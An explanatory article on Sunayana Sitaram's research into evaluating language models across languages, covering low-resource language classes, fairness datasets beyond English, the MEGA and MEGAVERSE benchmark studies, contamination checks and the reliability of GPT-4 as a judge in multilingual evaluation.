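# Sunayana Sitaram on evaluating language models fairly across languages and cultures

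## Up to early 2023: low-resource languages and the case for fairness research beyond English

Sunayana Sitaram is a Principal Researcher at Microsoft Research India who studies how well large language models work in languages other than English. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text and answers written instructions, called prompts. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. The best-known benchmarks are in English. Sitaram and her co-authors have spent years testing models in other languages and studying what those tests can show.

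### From speech synthesis to code-mixing

Sitaram's interest in the subject predates LLMs. In a 2024 Microsoft Research podcast, she traced it to a meeting she had as an undergraduate with the principal of a school for blind children in Ahmedabad, where she grew up. The principal, who was visually impaired himself, relied on software that recognised printed text and read his letters aloud. It worked for English, but he had nothing similar for Gujarati, his native language, and Sitaram took on the problem as her undergraduate project.

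Sitaram finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015, with a thesis on pronunciation modelling for low-resource languages, according to her page at Microsoft Research. A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data, even if many people speak it. Sitaram, Jeblee and Black (2015), in *Using Acoustics to Improve Pronunciation for Synthesis of Low Resource Languages*, worked on speech synthesis for scripts that leave out short vowels. A fluent reader can supply the vowels, but a program needs rules or a tool to restore them, and a low-resource language may have neither. In *Text to Speech in New Languages without a Standardized Orthography*, Sitaram, Anumanchipalli and colleagues built synthetic voices from recordings alone for languages with no standard spelling.

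After her doctorate, Sitaram joined Microsoft Research India and turned to code-mixing, the use of two or more languages in one conversation or sentence. Multilingual people do it all the time, but mostly in speech and informal chat, so usable text is scarce even when both languages have plenty of their own. *Language Modeling for Code-Mixing* (Pratapa, Bhat and colleagues, including Sitaram, 2018) addressed this shortage by generating artificial sentences from a linguistic theory of where speakers can switch languages. These sentences improved a model when combined with real examples, while randomly mixed sentences did not help.

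The best-known work from this period is *GLUECoS* (Khanuja, Dandapat and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark Sitaram co-authored. It has six tasks for English mixed with Hindi, four of which it also covers for English mixed with Spanish. The tasks range from labelling the language of each word, the easiest, to inference, the hardest, in which a model reads a snippet of mixed-language conversation and decides whether a statement follows from it or contradicts it. The main model tested was multilingual BERT, which Google had trained on monolingual text in 104 languages. It scored about 96 out of 100 on labelling words. On inference, where guessing would get about half right, it got 61.1% right, and 63.1% after extra training on mostly artificial mixed-language text.

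The low score matters more than the gain. The inference test had only 130 items, so two percentage points amount to two or three answers, and the same extra training lowered the score in question answering. *A Survey of Code-switching*, which Sitaram wrote with A. Seza Doğruöz and two others in 2021, describes wider limits: GLUECoS and a similar benchmark from the same year covered a handful of language pairs, and many of their tasks consisted of tweets.

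### Six classes of languages

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020), by Joshi, Santy and other colleagues at Sitaram's lab, gave researchers a way to describe how little data a language has. It sorted nearly 2,500 languages into classes by counting their labelled datasets in two large catalogues and, for unlabelled text, their Wikipedia pages. Labelled data is text to which people have added the right answers. Later multilingual studies use these classes.

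| Class | Name | Supply of data | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labels | Bhojpuri, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A few labelled datasets | Zulu, Konkani | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Much text, too few labels | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
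| 4 | Underdogs | Text to rival class 5, fewer labels | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | Plenty of both | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The number of speakers explains little of this. Joshi and colleagues count about 29 million native speakers of Dutch and 18 million of Somali, but two million Wikipedia articles in Dutch and 5,500 in Somali. India's languages span most of the scale. *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings* (Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram, 2023) lists Hindi in class 4, Bengali in class 3, Marathi and Punjabi in class 2, and Gujarati, the language of the school principal, in class 1.

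The scheme is crude, since a tiny dataset counts as much as a huge one. It also dates from before ChatGPT. Sitaram pointed out in the Microsoft Research podcast that LLMs depend much less on labelled data than earlier models did, which makes the count of labelled data somewhat less important. She still thought the overall picture was similar, because a few languages also dominate the web.

### Why an English score says little about another language

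The most obvious reason is that Hindi, Malayalam and Kannada each make up a tiny share of a general-purpose model's training data. Sitaram reported that abilities people expect from using a model in English, such as good reasoning, may be missing in other languages. Script is another reason. A component called a tokenizer cuts text into pieces before the model processes it, and in 2024 Sitaram described the tokenizers then in use as favouring languages in the Latin script.

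Grammar may matter too. Joshi and colleagues found that 549 of the 1,139 categories in a database of grammatical features occurred in languages of classes 0 to 2 but in none of the better-supplied languages. They also compared Amharic and Arabic, which belong to the same language family. A multilingual system matching English sentences with their translations failed 61% of the time for Amharic and 8% for Arabic. Amharic has nine of the 549 categories and Arabic has none. But Amharic also has far less data, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to grammar.

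Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, describe English test items that express a stereotype about gender and physical activity through rugby or a "star quarterback". The team behind a Korean version replaced rugby with basketball. A literal translation would have tested the model's knowledge of foreign sports.

LLMs bring two further complications. One is contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, which can inflate its score. Sitaram said that many Indian-language benchmarks were translations of English ones and were already in the training data of large models. The other is the use of LLM judges, language models that score or compare other models' answers, in place of native speakers. She warned that these models are poor judges in languages they don't handle well.

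### The 2023 survey of fairness research

*Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* (Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury, February 2023) reviews existing research on whom language models harm, without new experiments. It covers two kinds of harm. Representational harm includes stereotypes about a group and the group's absence from the data. Allocational harm is an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, and the authors count worse performance in languages with fewer resources as one form of it.

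They found very little to review. Their table of fairness datasets beyond English has seven entries, which together cover eleven other languages, most of them European. Four deal only with gender, and none includes an Indian language or covers caste or religion. They knew of no work on bias in code-mixed text. They also doubted the English research that others might copy. Most of it measured bias in the numbers a model uses to represent words, and several studies had found that such measurements do not correlate with how the model behaves in actual tasks.

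Their first argument against applying English tests unchanged to other languages concerns grammar. A common method checks whether the word for an occupation lies closer, in the model's numerical space, to male words or to female ones. In Spanish, *hombre* (man) is masculine in both grammar and meaning, whereas *agua* (water) is feminine only in grammar. A test that cannot separate grammatical gender from meaning will mistake grammar for prejudice. Zhou and colleagues separated the two in 2019 and still found signs of bias in the part that carries meaning, but this work has to be done for each type of language. Words for relatives also often have no exact counterpart in another language, and some languages change the pronoun for a person according to the social relation between the speakers.

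The harder difficulty, to my reader's eye as much as to the authors', lies in the groups themselves.

  

An English test has no item about the Aravanis of India or the Māhūs of Hawaii, both non-binary identities, and a model's training data probably includes few texts about them. In Myanmar, the term *Acault* does not distinguish between transsexualism, transvestism and homosexuality, so a test with separate categories would not fit. Caste matters in both India and Nepal, but the two countries differ in which castes are represented and in what people call them. Translating an English test cannot add any of this. The survey does report one successful use of translation, in which Kaneko and colleagues (2022) measured gender bias in eight languages with parallel translations and got scores that correlated highly with human annotations. That result covers only gender, in fairly well-resourced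 languages.

### Can fairness datasets scale?

The authors conclude from this diversity that nobody can build fairness datasets for every language and culture, and that measurement must "evolve beyond the current dataset-driven practices". Dialects differ within a single language, populations mix, and usage keeps changing. The argument rests on variety alone, with no estimate of what one dataset costs or how many would be enough. The authors also reject as impractical a rival proposal from Talat and colleagues to develop systems for specific cultural contexts and use them only there.

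Their alternative recommendations are thin. They recommend interdisciplinary and multicultural teams, advise against direct translation where fairness is critical, and want models to incorporate "shared value systems" that take diverse cultures into account. They do not explain who would decide which values are shared, or how to measure success. They also ask for better benchmarks that cover more cultures, though they have just said that this approach cannot scale. Sitaram and Choudhury had already co-written a paper with a possible alternative. *Beyond Static Models and Test Sets* (Ahuja, Dandapat and colleagues, 2022) estimated a model's performance in a language from facts about its data and grammar, without a test set in that language. The estimates were often as good as those from translated tests. The survey does not discuss whether the same method could work for bias.

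Within months Sitaram was building a fairness dataset herself, with Vashishtha and colleagues. They translated 14 English sentence templates into six Indian languages and had native speakers correct them. Even "{PERSON} likes to {BLANK}" needed two Hindi versions, because Hindi verbs agree with the subject's gender. On a scale where 1 is fully biased, the multilingual model XLM-R scored 0.78 in English and 0.89 on average in the Indian languages. Retraining it on English sentences with the genders swapped cut the English score to 0.61, but the Indian average fell only to 0.85, and the Hindi score did not change. Retraining it on swapped sentences in all six Indian languages together cut the Indian average to 0.77.

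A remedy in English does little for Hindi, but a remedy in one language can help related ones, so perhaps not every language needs a full dataset of its own. However, the templates were largely culturally neutral, which avoids the problem the survey had raised. Addressing that problem takes more labour. In *Akal Badi ya Bias*, Hada, Diddee and colleagues (2024) ran field studies with rural and low-income women to collect sentences that show gender bias in Hindi alone.

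Larger collections have followed. *SeeGULL Multilingual* (2024) contains 25,861 stereotypes in 20 languages, and only about 5% of them also occur in the earlier English set, which strongly supports the survey's warning about translation. *SAFARI* (2026) adds stereotypes in 15 languages from 410 people in four African countries. So datasets can grow well beyond what existed in early 2023, but they have grown unevenly. Gamboa and colleagues reviewed 106 papers published up to the end of 2024 and counted bias tests in 67 languages. About 70% of the single-language tests were for languages in classes 4 and 5. Hausa and Javanese, both among the 35 most widely spoken languages, had none.

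Cheaper methods have so far favoured the same well-resourced languages. *EuroGEST* (2025) uses machine translation to extend a gender-bias test to 29 European languages, chosen because they have relatively plentiful data. *StereoTales* (2026) comes closer to what the survey called for. Models write open-ended stories in ten languages, and the researchers look for stereotypes in the results instead of testing a fixed list. But native speakers still had to translate the prompts by hand. The survey's claim therefore holds for complete coverage, but it leaves open what to do about the sixty-eighth language.

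A bias score also means little if the model barely understands the question. In a pilot with items written for Swahili and Yoruba, *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) found stereotype scores near zero and attributed them to limited language ability rather than fairness. Researchers have to measure that ability first, which Sitaram and her colleagues set out to do with MEGA, the project they began when ChatGPT appeared.

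## 2023 and 2024: MEGA and MEGAVERSE measure the gap between English and other languages

Sitaram and her co-authors measured the gap in two rounds. First, Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues (2023), in *MEGA*, ran four LLMs on 16 existing test sets covering 70 languages. Then Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *MEGAVERSE*, extended the work to 22 test sets, 83 languages, more families of models, and images, and revised the paper in 2024. (Two different Ahujas led the studies: Kabir the first and Sanchit the second.)

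MEGA tested three OpenAI models (GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-Turbo) and BLOOMZ, an open model trained on text in 46 languages. The team wanted to know how much worse these LLMs performed in other languages than in English, and whether they did better than the previous generation of models.

The older models were general multilingual models, such as Microsoft's TULRv6, that researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further on many labelled examples of a single task. In MEGA those examples were nearly always in English, and the models were then tested on the same task in other languages. The LLMs were not fine-tuned for the task and had only a handful of examples in the prompt.

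### How MEGA built its prompts

Each prompt began with an instruction, continued with a few solved examples and ended with the test item. A template turned every item into readable text, and another rule turned its stored label into a word. With *k* examples, that gives:

*prompt = instruction + (example 1 + answer 1) + … + (example k + answer k) + test item*

The team picked the examples at random, usually eight of them, or four where the texts were long. For an item in Urdu, there were three ways to fill in this formula:

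- **Monolingual:** the examples and the test item are all in Urdu.
- **Zero-shot cross-lingual:** the examples are in English and the test item is in Urdu. "Zero-shot" means that the model sees no solved example in the language of the test.
- **Translate-test:** the examples are in English, and Bing Translator turns the test item into English too.

When the examples in the prompt were in English, GPT-3.5-Turbo often responded to items in Quechua or Haitian Creole with an apology for not understanding the language. It almost never did so when the examples were in the same language as the item.

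All instructions and templates were in English. For each task, the team kept the template that worked best on English items, since tuning one for every language would have cost too much. This may have favoured English, but it's hard to say by how much, because when the team tuned the prompt separately for two languages, the score rose for Haitian Creole but fell for Tamil.

### Mostly behind the older models

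These are average scores across languages in four of the test sets:

| Test set | Task | TULRv6 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 88.8 | 75.4 | 62.1 |
| PAWS-X | Decide whether two sentences mean the same | 93.2 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| TyDiQA | Find the answer to a question in a passage | 84.6 | 71.5 | 60.1 |
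| XCOPA | Choose the likelier of two causes or effects | 82.2 | 89.7 | 79.1 |

The fine-tuned model, TULRv6, did much better than GPT-4 on the first three tasks. GPT-4 did better overall on XCOPA, but not in every language. According to MEGAVERSE's per-language tables, GPT-4 was far ahead in Estonian (98.8% to 77.4%) and Swahili (94.4% to 69.4%), but behind in Tamil (79.6% to 85.4%). In Quechua, neither model did much better than guessing, which would get half the answers right.

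In the same tables, the gap between English and Urdu on XNLI widened from TULRv6 to the later GPT models. TULRv6 scored 93.3% in English and 82.7% in Urdu, a gap of about 11 points. The gap was about 17 points for GPT-4 (84.9% and 68.1%) and 27 for GPT-3.5-Turbo (76.2% and 49.1%). The GPT models scored lower than TULRv6 in both languages, with a larger drop in Urdu. The wider gap therefore did not come from a jump in English performance, which Sitaram said in the Microsoft Research podcast had sometimes left other languages behind.

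Code-mixed text brought the clearest progress, but not on every task. On the English-Hindi inference test in GLUECoS, GPT-4 scored 90.4%, up from 63.1% for multilingual BERT. But GPT-4 did worse than multilingual BERT at classifying the sentiment of English-Spanish tweets, scoring 45.5% against 69.3%.

Translating test items into English helped most where a model was weakest. It raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores in Burmese, Tamil and Telugu by more than 30% in relative terms. The model's Urdu score on XNLI rose less, from 49.1% to 54%, still 22 points below its English score. GPT-4 mostly did as well without translation. But on XStoryCloze, where a model chooses the right ending for a short story, translation raised its Burmese score from 77.6% to 93.2%, so its trouble was evidently with Burmese rather than with the stories.

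Translation can also lower scores. On XCOPA, it raised GPT-4's score from 58.6% to 85.8% in Quechua but lowered it from 94.4% to 83.4% in Swahili. The team didn't use it for most question answering because the correct answer is a span of the original passage and may not line up with the translated text. I suspect the good results overstate the method's benefit. XNLI and XStoryCloze were translated from English, so translating an item back produces something close to the original.

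### Tokenizers and training data

The MEGA team looked at two possible causes. One was tokenizer fertility, the average number of pieces a model's tokenizer splits a word into. For OpenAI's models it was about 10 in Malayalam and Tamil, so the tokenizer was in effect splitting words into single bytes, the smallest units in which a computer stores text.

This raises the price of using a model, because companies charge by the piece, or token. At a fertility of 10, a 200-word message in Malayalam takes about 2,000 tokens. A 200-word message in English takes about 260, by the common rule of thumb of 1.3 tokens per word. That is a ratio of nearly eight to one, but a Malayalam word often expresses what takes several words in English, so the ratio for messages with the same meaning is lower. The Malayalam speaker still pays more, both for the message and for any answer in Malayalam.

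High fertility also takes up more of a model's context window. The older text-davinci-003 could handle 4,096 tokens at once, so two such messages would almost fill it. For question answering in Indian languages, the team had to retrieve parts of the passages and supply only those, and the retrieval was imperfect. They largely blamed this for the model's score of 8.4. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which could handle 16,000 tokens, scored 38.2.

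MEGA also compared models' scores with fertility and with the amount of training text in each language. On six tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored lower in languages with higher fertility, with a correlation stronger than 0.7. OpenAI had not published training text figures for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so MEGA used those for the earlier GPT-3, about 93% of whose text was English. On four tasks, models did better in languages with more text.

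These correlations don't prove causation. Languages with little training text also tend to be poorly tokenized, so the two explanations are hard to separate, and many of these languages also differ from English in script and grammar. Some of the tests cover very few languages (PAWS-X has seven), and on other tasks neither factor explained much. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, somebody would have to train two models that differ only in their tokenizers.

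The team tried to separate the two by comparing French and Japanese. Fertility was similar in both, but GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 72.1% in French and about 67% in Japanese on PAWS-X. GPT-3's training data had 3.5 billion tokens of French and only 214 million of Japanese, which the team took as a partial explanation. I find this example weak because TULRv6, which had different training data, also did worse in Japanese (89.4% against 95.6%), while for GPT-4 the difference was only about one point. Perhaps the Japanese items are harder.

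### The extra gap in small models

MEGAVERSE added Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini-Pro, along with smaller or open models: Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. Its most useful finding is that smaller models lose more when they leave English. Belebele, a reading test with four possible answers per question, shows this well:

| Model | English | Arabic | Hebrew | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 90.8 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 83.4 |
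| Llama 2 70B | 78.8 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 38.9 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 66.3 | 45.7 | 44.7 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 65.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gemini-Pro lost about 7 points between English and Thai, and Llama 2 lost 40. The Llama scores come from Belebele's creators, who may have used a different set-up, but the MEGAVERSE team ran Gemma itself, and it lost almost 19 points. For a start-up, Sitaram said in the podcast, this means that a cheaper model that seems adequate in English may not be adequate in the customers' language.

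However, some of the scores can't reflect language ability. Guessing would get about 25% on Belebele, so a score of zero means Mistral failed to give an answer the researchers could use. PaLM 2 got 0.7% on the Hindi part of XStoryCloze, where guessing would get about half. GPT-4's results on Belebele are odd in another way, with 91.8% in Arabic, 79.0% in English and 61.0% in Hungarian. A model that doesn't follow the answer format is a nuisance for users, but the fault may lie in the prompt or the software that reads the answers.

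Translation is better evidence because it shows whether a model can both read and write a language. MEGAVERSE scored each translation by how many short runs of characters and words it shared with a human one. Llama 2 70B scored 30.3 when translating Hindi conversations into English, but 1.3 in the other direction. IndicTrans2, a system built for Indian languages, scored 60.1 into English and 49.6 into Hindi, so the scoring method accounts for only a small part of Llama's drop.

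Even the best LLM scored poorly in some African languages. On AfriQA, a set of questions without an accompanying passage, GPT-4 averaged 27.9 out of 100 across ten languages, while Gemma averaged 0.2. GPT-4's scores ranged from 11.6 in Wolof to 44.7 in Igbo.

The image tests followed a similar pattern. In one, a model is given two pictures and must label a statement about them true or false. GPT-4-Vision averaged 77% accuracy across Indonesian, Turkish, Chinese, Swahili and Tamil, while the open LLaVA models scored near or below chance. In a captioning test, GPT-4-Vision scored 39.6 in French and 10.2 in Chinese, but that score counts shared runs of characters, so it is a poor way to compare languages in different scripts.

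### Is the true gap larger than the measured one?

All these scores are reliable only if the models did not see the test items in training. The MEGA team made three rough checks. They asked GPT-4 to fill in a form describing each test set, checked whether the items could be read online without a download, and compared release dates with September 2021, when the model's training data ended. GPT-4 described eight of 15 test sets correctly. This is weak evidence that it had seen the items, since a model can learn what a test set looks like from a research paper.

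MEGAVERSE used a quiz to check whether the commercial models had already seen the test items. GPT-4 or PaLM 2 first wrote three altered versions of an item, then had to choose among those three and the original. A model that picks the original more often than chance has probably seen it. Four of the five test sets showed high contamination. For open models, MEGAVERSE used a test based on the order of the items. A published file lists its items in a fixed order, and a model that has never seen the file should assign that order no higher probability than a shuffled one.

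Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, applied the ordering test to seven newer open models and seven test sets, comparing the published order with 768 shuffles. They flagged a model and test set pair if chance would produce such a strong preference for the published order less than about once in 770 times, and 45 of the 49 pairs met this threshold.

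From its own checks the MEGA team drew a bold conclusion. Since LLMs did poorly outside English despite contamination, the real disparity "might be even greater" than the one they had measured. Simple arithmetic shows what this assumes:

*measured gap = true gap + (inflation in English − inflation in the other language)*

The true gap is larger than the measured one only if contamination has raised the other language's score more than it has raised the English score. If it has raised both equally, the two gaps are equal. If it has raised the English score more, the true gap is smaller.

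MEGA presented no evidence on this point. The ordering test can't provide any, because it pools all the languages in a test set and gives only a yes or no. The quiz in MEGAVERSE gives results by language, but they are mixed. On XNLI, where 0 means chance and 1 a perfect score, GPT-4 scored 0.45 in both English and Urdu, and 0.08 in Chinese. The team warned that such differences may come from badly altered versions in languages the model handles poorly. Later evidence from Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, leans against MEGA. They found that models generally recognised English items more often than others, though their method may work less well in low-resource languages. Contamination is therefore a good reason to distrust the size of the measured gap, but MEGA's claim that contamination hides a larger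 one has little support.

### The gap since 2025

Every model tested in MEGA and MEGAVERSE is now obsolete, and their scores can't be used to estimate the gap in late 2026. Developers often don't publish newer multilingual scores. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 35% reported no multilingual test set at all. The rest mostly relied on a few benchmarks.

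Stanford HAI's *Mind the Language Gap* (2025) still described most major LLMs as underperforming outside English, especially in low-resource languages. But models may no longer perform best in English. *Multilingual large language models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested three popular models' comprehension in 12 languages. The models were remarkably accurate, though below human level in every language, and they consistently did better in several Romance languages than in English, even in some with fewer resources. The test covered five language families, but not the Dravidian languages of southern India or the Bantu languages of Africa. The gap is probably small for well-resourced languages and larger, though poorly measured, for the rest, but this evidence does not show its size for the strongest current models.

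A gap can also reopen when somebody updates a model after its initial training. *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, PNAS, December 2025), which Sitaram co-authored, studied how models learn new facts in 17 languages. To make sure the facts were new, the researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 questions and answers about a future world, such as how people track their health in 2048. They used Google Translate to translate these into the other 16 languages. They then taught the facts to two fairly small models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, either by fine-tuning or by placing them in the prompt.

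With fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini answered about 80% of the questions correctly after three rounds of training in high-resource languages, and it later passed 90%. In low-resource languages, it needed eight rounds to reach about 80% and then levelled off. The model also transferred facts poorly between languages. After learning them in English, it answered 97% of the questions correctly in English but only 19% in Zulu. Putting the facts in the prompt gave better results than fine-tuning.

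The team also taught the models conflicting facts in two languages and asked about them in a third. When the two languages were English and Turkmen, GPT-4o-mini gave the English version about 70% of the time on average, although neither version was better supported. *Faux Polyglot* (Sharma et al., 2025) found a related bias in how LLMs use documents. When no document is in the language of the question, they favor those in high-resource languages.

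In a last experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the models wrong answers to common-sense questions, for example that water turns to steam when it freezes. The models were less easily misled in high-resource languages. The published version lists the make-up of the training data and the design of the tokenizer among the likely causes, as MEGA did. Part of the difference could also come from the machine translation. The team checked it by translating the items back into English, but this check can miss Zulu or Turkmen sentences that a native speaker would find strange.

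The gap also seems to affect who uses AI at all. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues estimated that the share of people using AI in countries with low-resource languages is about 20% lower than expected from their economies and populations. They attribute this to AI's poor performance in the local languages. Their statistical adjustment can't rule out other differences between the countries as the cause, but the result fits the performance gap that Sitaram and her colleagues had found in the models.

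## 2023 and 2024: testing whether a language model can judge answers in other languages

Most of the tests in MEGA and MEGAVERSE had fixed right answers, which a program can check. But people also ask LLMs to write letters, summarise documents and give advice, which have no answer key. Native speakers can judge this work best, but they are expensive, slow and hard to find in some languages, while an LLM is cheap and fast. In three studies from 2023 and 2024, Sitaram and her co-authors tested whether an LLM's judgments match people's.

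They used judges in two ways. In direct assessment, the judge scores a single answer against a rubric. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers to the same question or calls a tie.

### GPT-4 and 20,000 human judgments

In *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023) used direct assessment on about 7,400 texts from a writing application that ran on GPT-4. The application wrote documents from a short prompt, continued or connected existing passages, and summarised documents. Three people rated each text, for a total of over 20,000 human judgments. GPT-4 then rated the same texts, so it was judging its own output.

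Three of the five measures had scores from 0 to 2: linguistic acceptability (whether the text sounds right to a native speaker), content quality, and task quality (whether the text does what the prompt asked). The other two were yes-or-no questions, one about hallucinations (invented or unsupported content) and one about problematic content (such as offensive remarks).

The test should have been fairly easy for GPT-4, since it covered only languages with plenty of data: English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Italian, Brazilian Portuguese and Czech. The team measured agreement using weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to frequent scores. GPT-4's agreement with the human majority was 0.97 in English and 0.78 in Japanese. The human raters' agreement with one another was 0.98 in English and 0.91 in Japanese, so Japanese was somewhat harder for them too, but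 much harder for GPT-4.

GPT-4 gave most texts the top score, even when human raters disagreed or scored them lower. In Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, the raters disagreed about roughly a quarter of the texts, and GPT-4 almost never gave those texts a 0 or a 1.

This makes the high agreement hard to interpret. Suppose that people give the top score to 90 texts out of 100, and that a judge gives it to all 100. The judge agrees with people 90% of the time but has missed every one of the ten poorer texts. Its weighted F1 would be 0.85, which is higher than GPT-4's in Japanese. Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

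*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the example, 95% of scores are top scores, so two scores picked at random would match 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

The real data had the same problem. Hada and his co-authors acknowledged that people had rated most of the texts highly, so they could not tell whether GPT-4 agreed because it judged well or because it tended to give high scores. Kappa between GPT-4 and the human majority was only 0.18 in English and 0.02 in Japanese. The team distrusted these values because kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all scores are the same. However, the human raters scored the same texts and reached 0.47 and 0.44 among themselves. On problematic content,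 agreement was almost perfect and kappa was zero. The texts contained almost no such content, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4 would notice it.

The team also shuffled 10% of the words in some texts to see whether GPT-4 would lower its score for linguistic acceptability. GPT-4 never lowered its score for Chinese and Japanese documents written from a short prompt. The team suggests that flexible word order may explain this, but that explanation is doubtful for Chinese. The shuffling may instead have failed, since neither language puts spaces between words.

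Asking the model about one measure at a time helped a little, but adding solved examples to the prompt did not. Hada and colleagues advised anyone using an LLM judge to first check its judgments against those of native speakers of each language.

### METAL adds poorer texts

A better test needed to include bad texts. In *METAL*, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write two summaries of each of 1,000 news articles, 100 in each of ten languages. They used one prompt to request a summary that would score well on the five measures and another to request one that would score badly. For the bad summaries, they had to raise the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, because GPT-4 otherwise wrote decent summaries even when told to write bad ones. They kept one summary from each pair at random, and three native speakers rated it.

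Even so, people gave full marks for language to 62% of the "bad" summaries, against 65% of the "good" ones. But the ratings were much more varied than in the earlier study, and only 49% of all the summaries got full marks for task quality. Problematic content was still too rare for a proper test, at about 5%.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and PaLM 2 then judged the summaries. GPT-4 came closest to the human ratings when it had detailed instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did worst overall. The table gives weighted F1 scores for five of the languages. The human columns show how well the raters agreed with one another, and the GPT-4 columns show how well GPT-4 agreed with the raters' combined score.

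| Language | Acceptability: humans | Acceptability: GPT-4 | Task quality: humans | Task quality: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Swahili | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Hindi | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Japanese | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Bengali | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The amount of data in a language doesn't reliably predict these results. Japanese has far more data than Swahili, but GPT-4 was much better at judging whether text sounded natural in Swahili than in Japanese. In Bengali, GPT-4 did worse at this than GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored 0.44. So a developer can't assume that a judge that works in one language will work in another, or that the stronger model will judge better.

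The team also compared the reasons that people and models gave for their scores. PaLM 2 gave an Arabic summary full marks for language but described it as verbose and lacking natural rhythm. It marked down a Chinese summary for adding nothing new to the article, although a summary isn't supposed to add new information.

The human raters also made mistakes. One Hindi summary reported that a president had praised an incident, when in the article he had condemned it. All three raters gave the summary full marks for task quality, while GPT-4 and PaLM 2 gave it zero. The team's examples are a good argument against trusting a model judge's explanation, but they don't show how often those explanations are faulty. The team chose them from cases where the models and people disagreed, and did not count the faulty explanations.

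### Pariksha: ten Indian languages

Those two studies covered only two Indian languages, Hindi and Bengali. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages: Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Kannada, Marathi, Odia, Bengali, Gujarati and Punjabi. Native speakers wrote 20 questions for each language, five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. One of the Telugu questions asks why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child.

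The human raters and GPT-4 judged the same answers, using both pairwise comparison and direct assessment. The raters worked for Karya, a data company that employs people all over India, with a focus on rural and marginalised communities. They read the answers on a smartphone and, for pairwise comparisons, recorded a spoken reason for their choice.

Comparing every model with every other takes many judgments. The 20 models tested in Hindi make 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2), which gives 3,800 comparisons over 20 questions. The team repeated 10% of these with the two answers in reverse order, for a total of 4,180. Across all ten languages, GPT-4 made about 30,000 judgments and people made about 90,000, because three raters judged every item.

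These are the average kappa values:

| Task | Questions | Among humans | Humans and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | All | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Pairwise comparison | Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Pairwise comparison | Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Direct assessment | All | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Direct assessment | Cultural | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Direct assessment | Health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |

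When GPT-4 compared answers about health and finance, it agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another. It agreed with them much less when it scored a single answer (direct assessment), especially one about culture. Most human raters also found direct assessment harder, partly because they had to look up facts online, but their agreement dropped far less than GPT-4's. GPT-4 again scored answers too generously, and it missed hallucinations and grammatical mistakes that people caught.

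GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time when people had found hallucinations in both answers, compared with 53% for people. This isn't always wrong, since one flawed answer can be better than another. But in examples the team examined, GPT-4 chose even between two pieces of gibberish, and a confident hallucination could mislead it.

GPT-4 also seemed to favour itself. It ranked 1.4 places higher on average when it was the judge than when people were, the largest rise among the 11 models the team checked. Other biases were small. Reversing the order of the answers changed less than 10% of verdicts, whether GPT-4 or people were judging. Both slightly preferred longer answers, people a little more than GPT-4.

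### How much of the work can a judge take over?

The best argument for LLM judges is that they rank models well. Watts and colleagues compared the human and GPT-4 rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Tau averaged 0.76 for pairwise comparison and 0.65 for direct assessment. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.76 means the two rankings put 88% of model pairs in the same order.

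A ranking of models can be good even when the individual verdicts behind it are unreliable, because many of the errors cancel out. In Marathi, GPT-4 had some of its lowest agreement with people on individual comparisons, but its ranking of the models correlated with theirs at 0.82. A start-up that wants a rough idea of which models handle Marathi best could get one from GPT-4 without hiring people to judge the answers.

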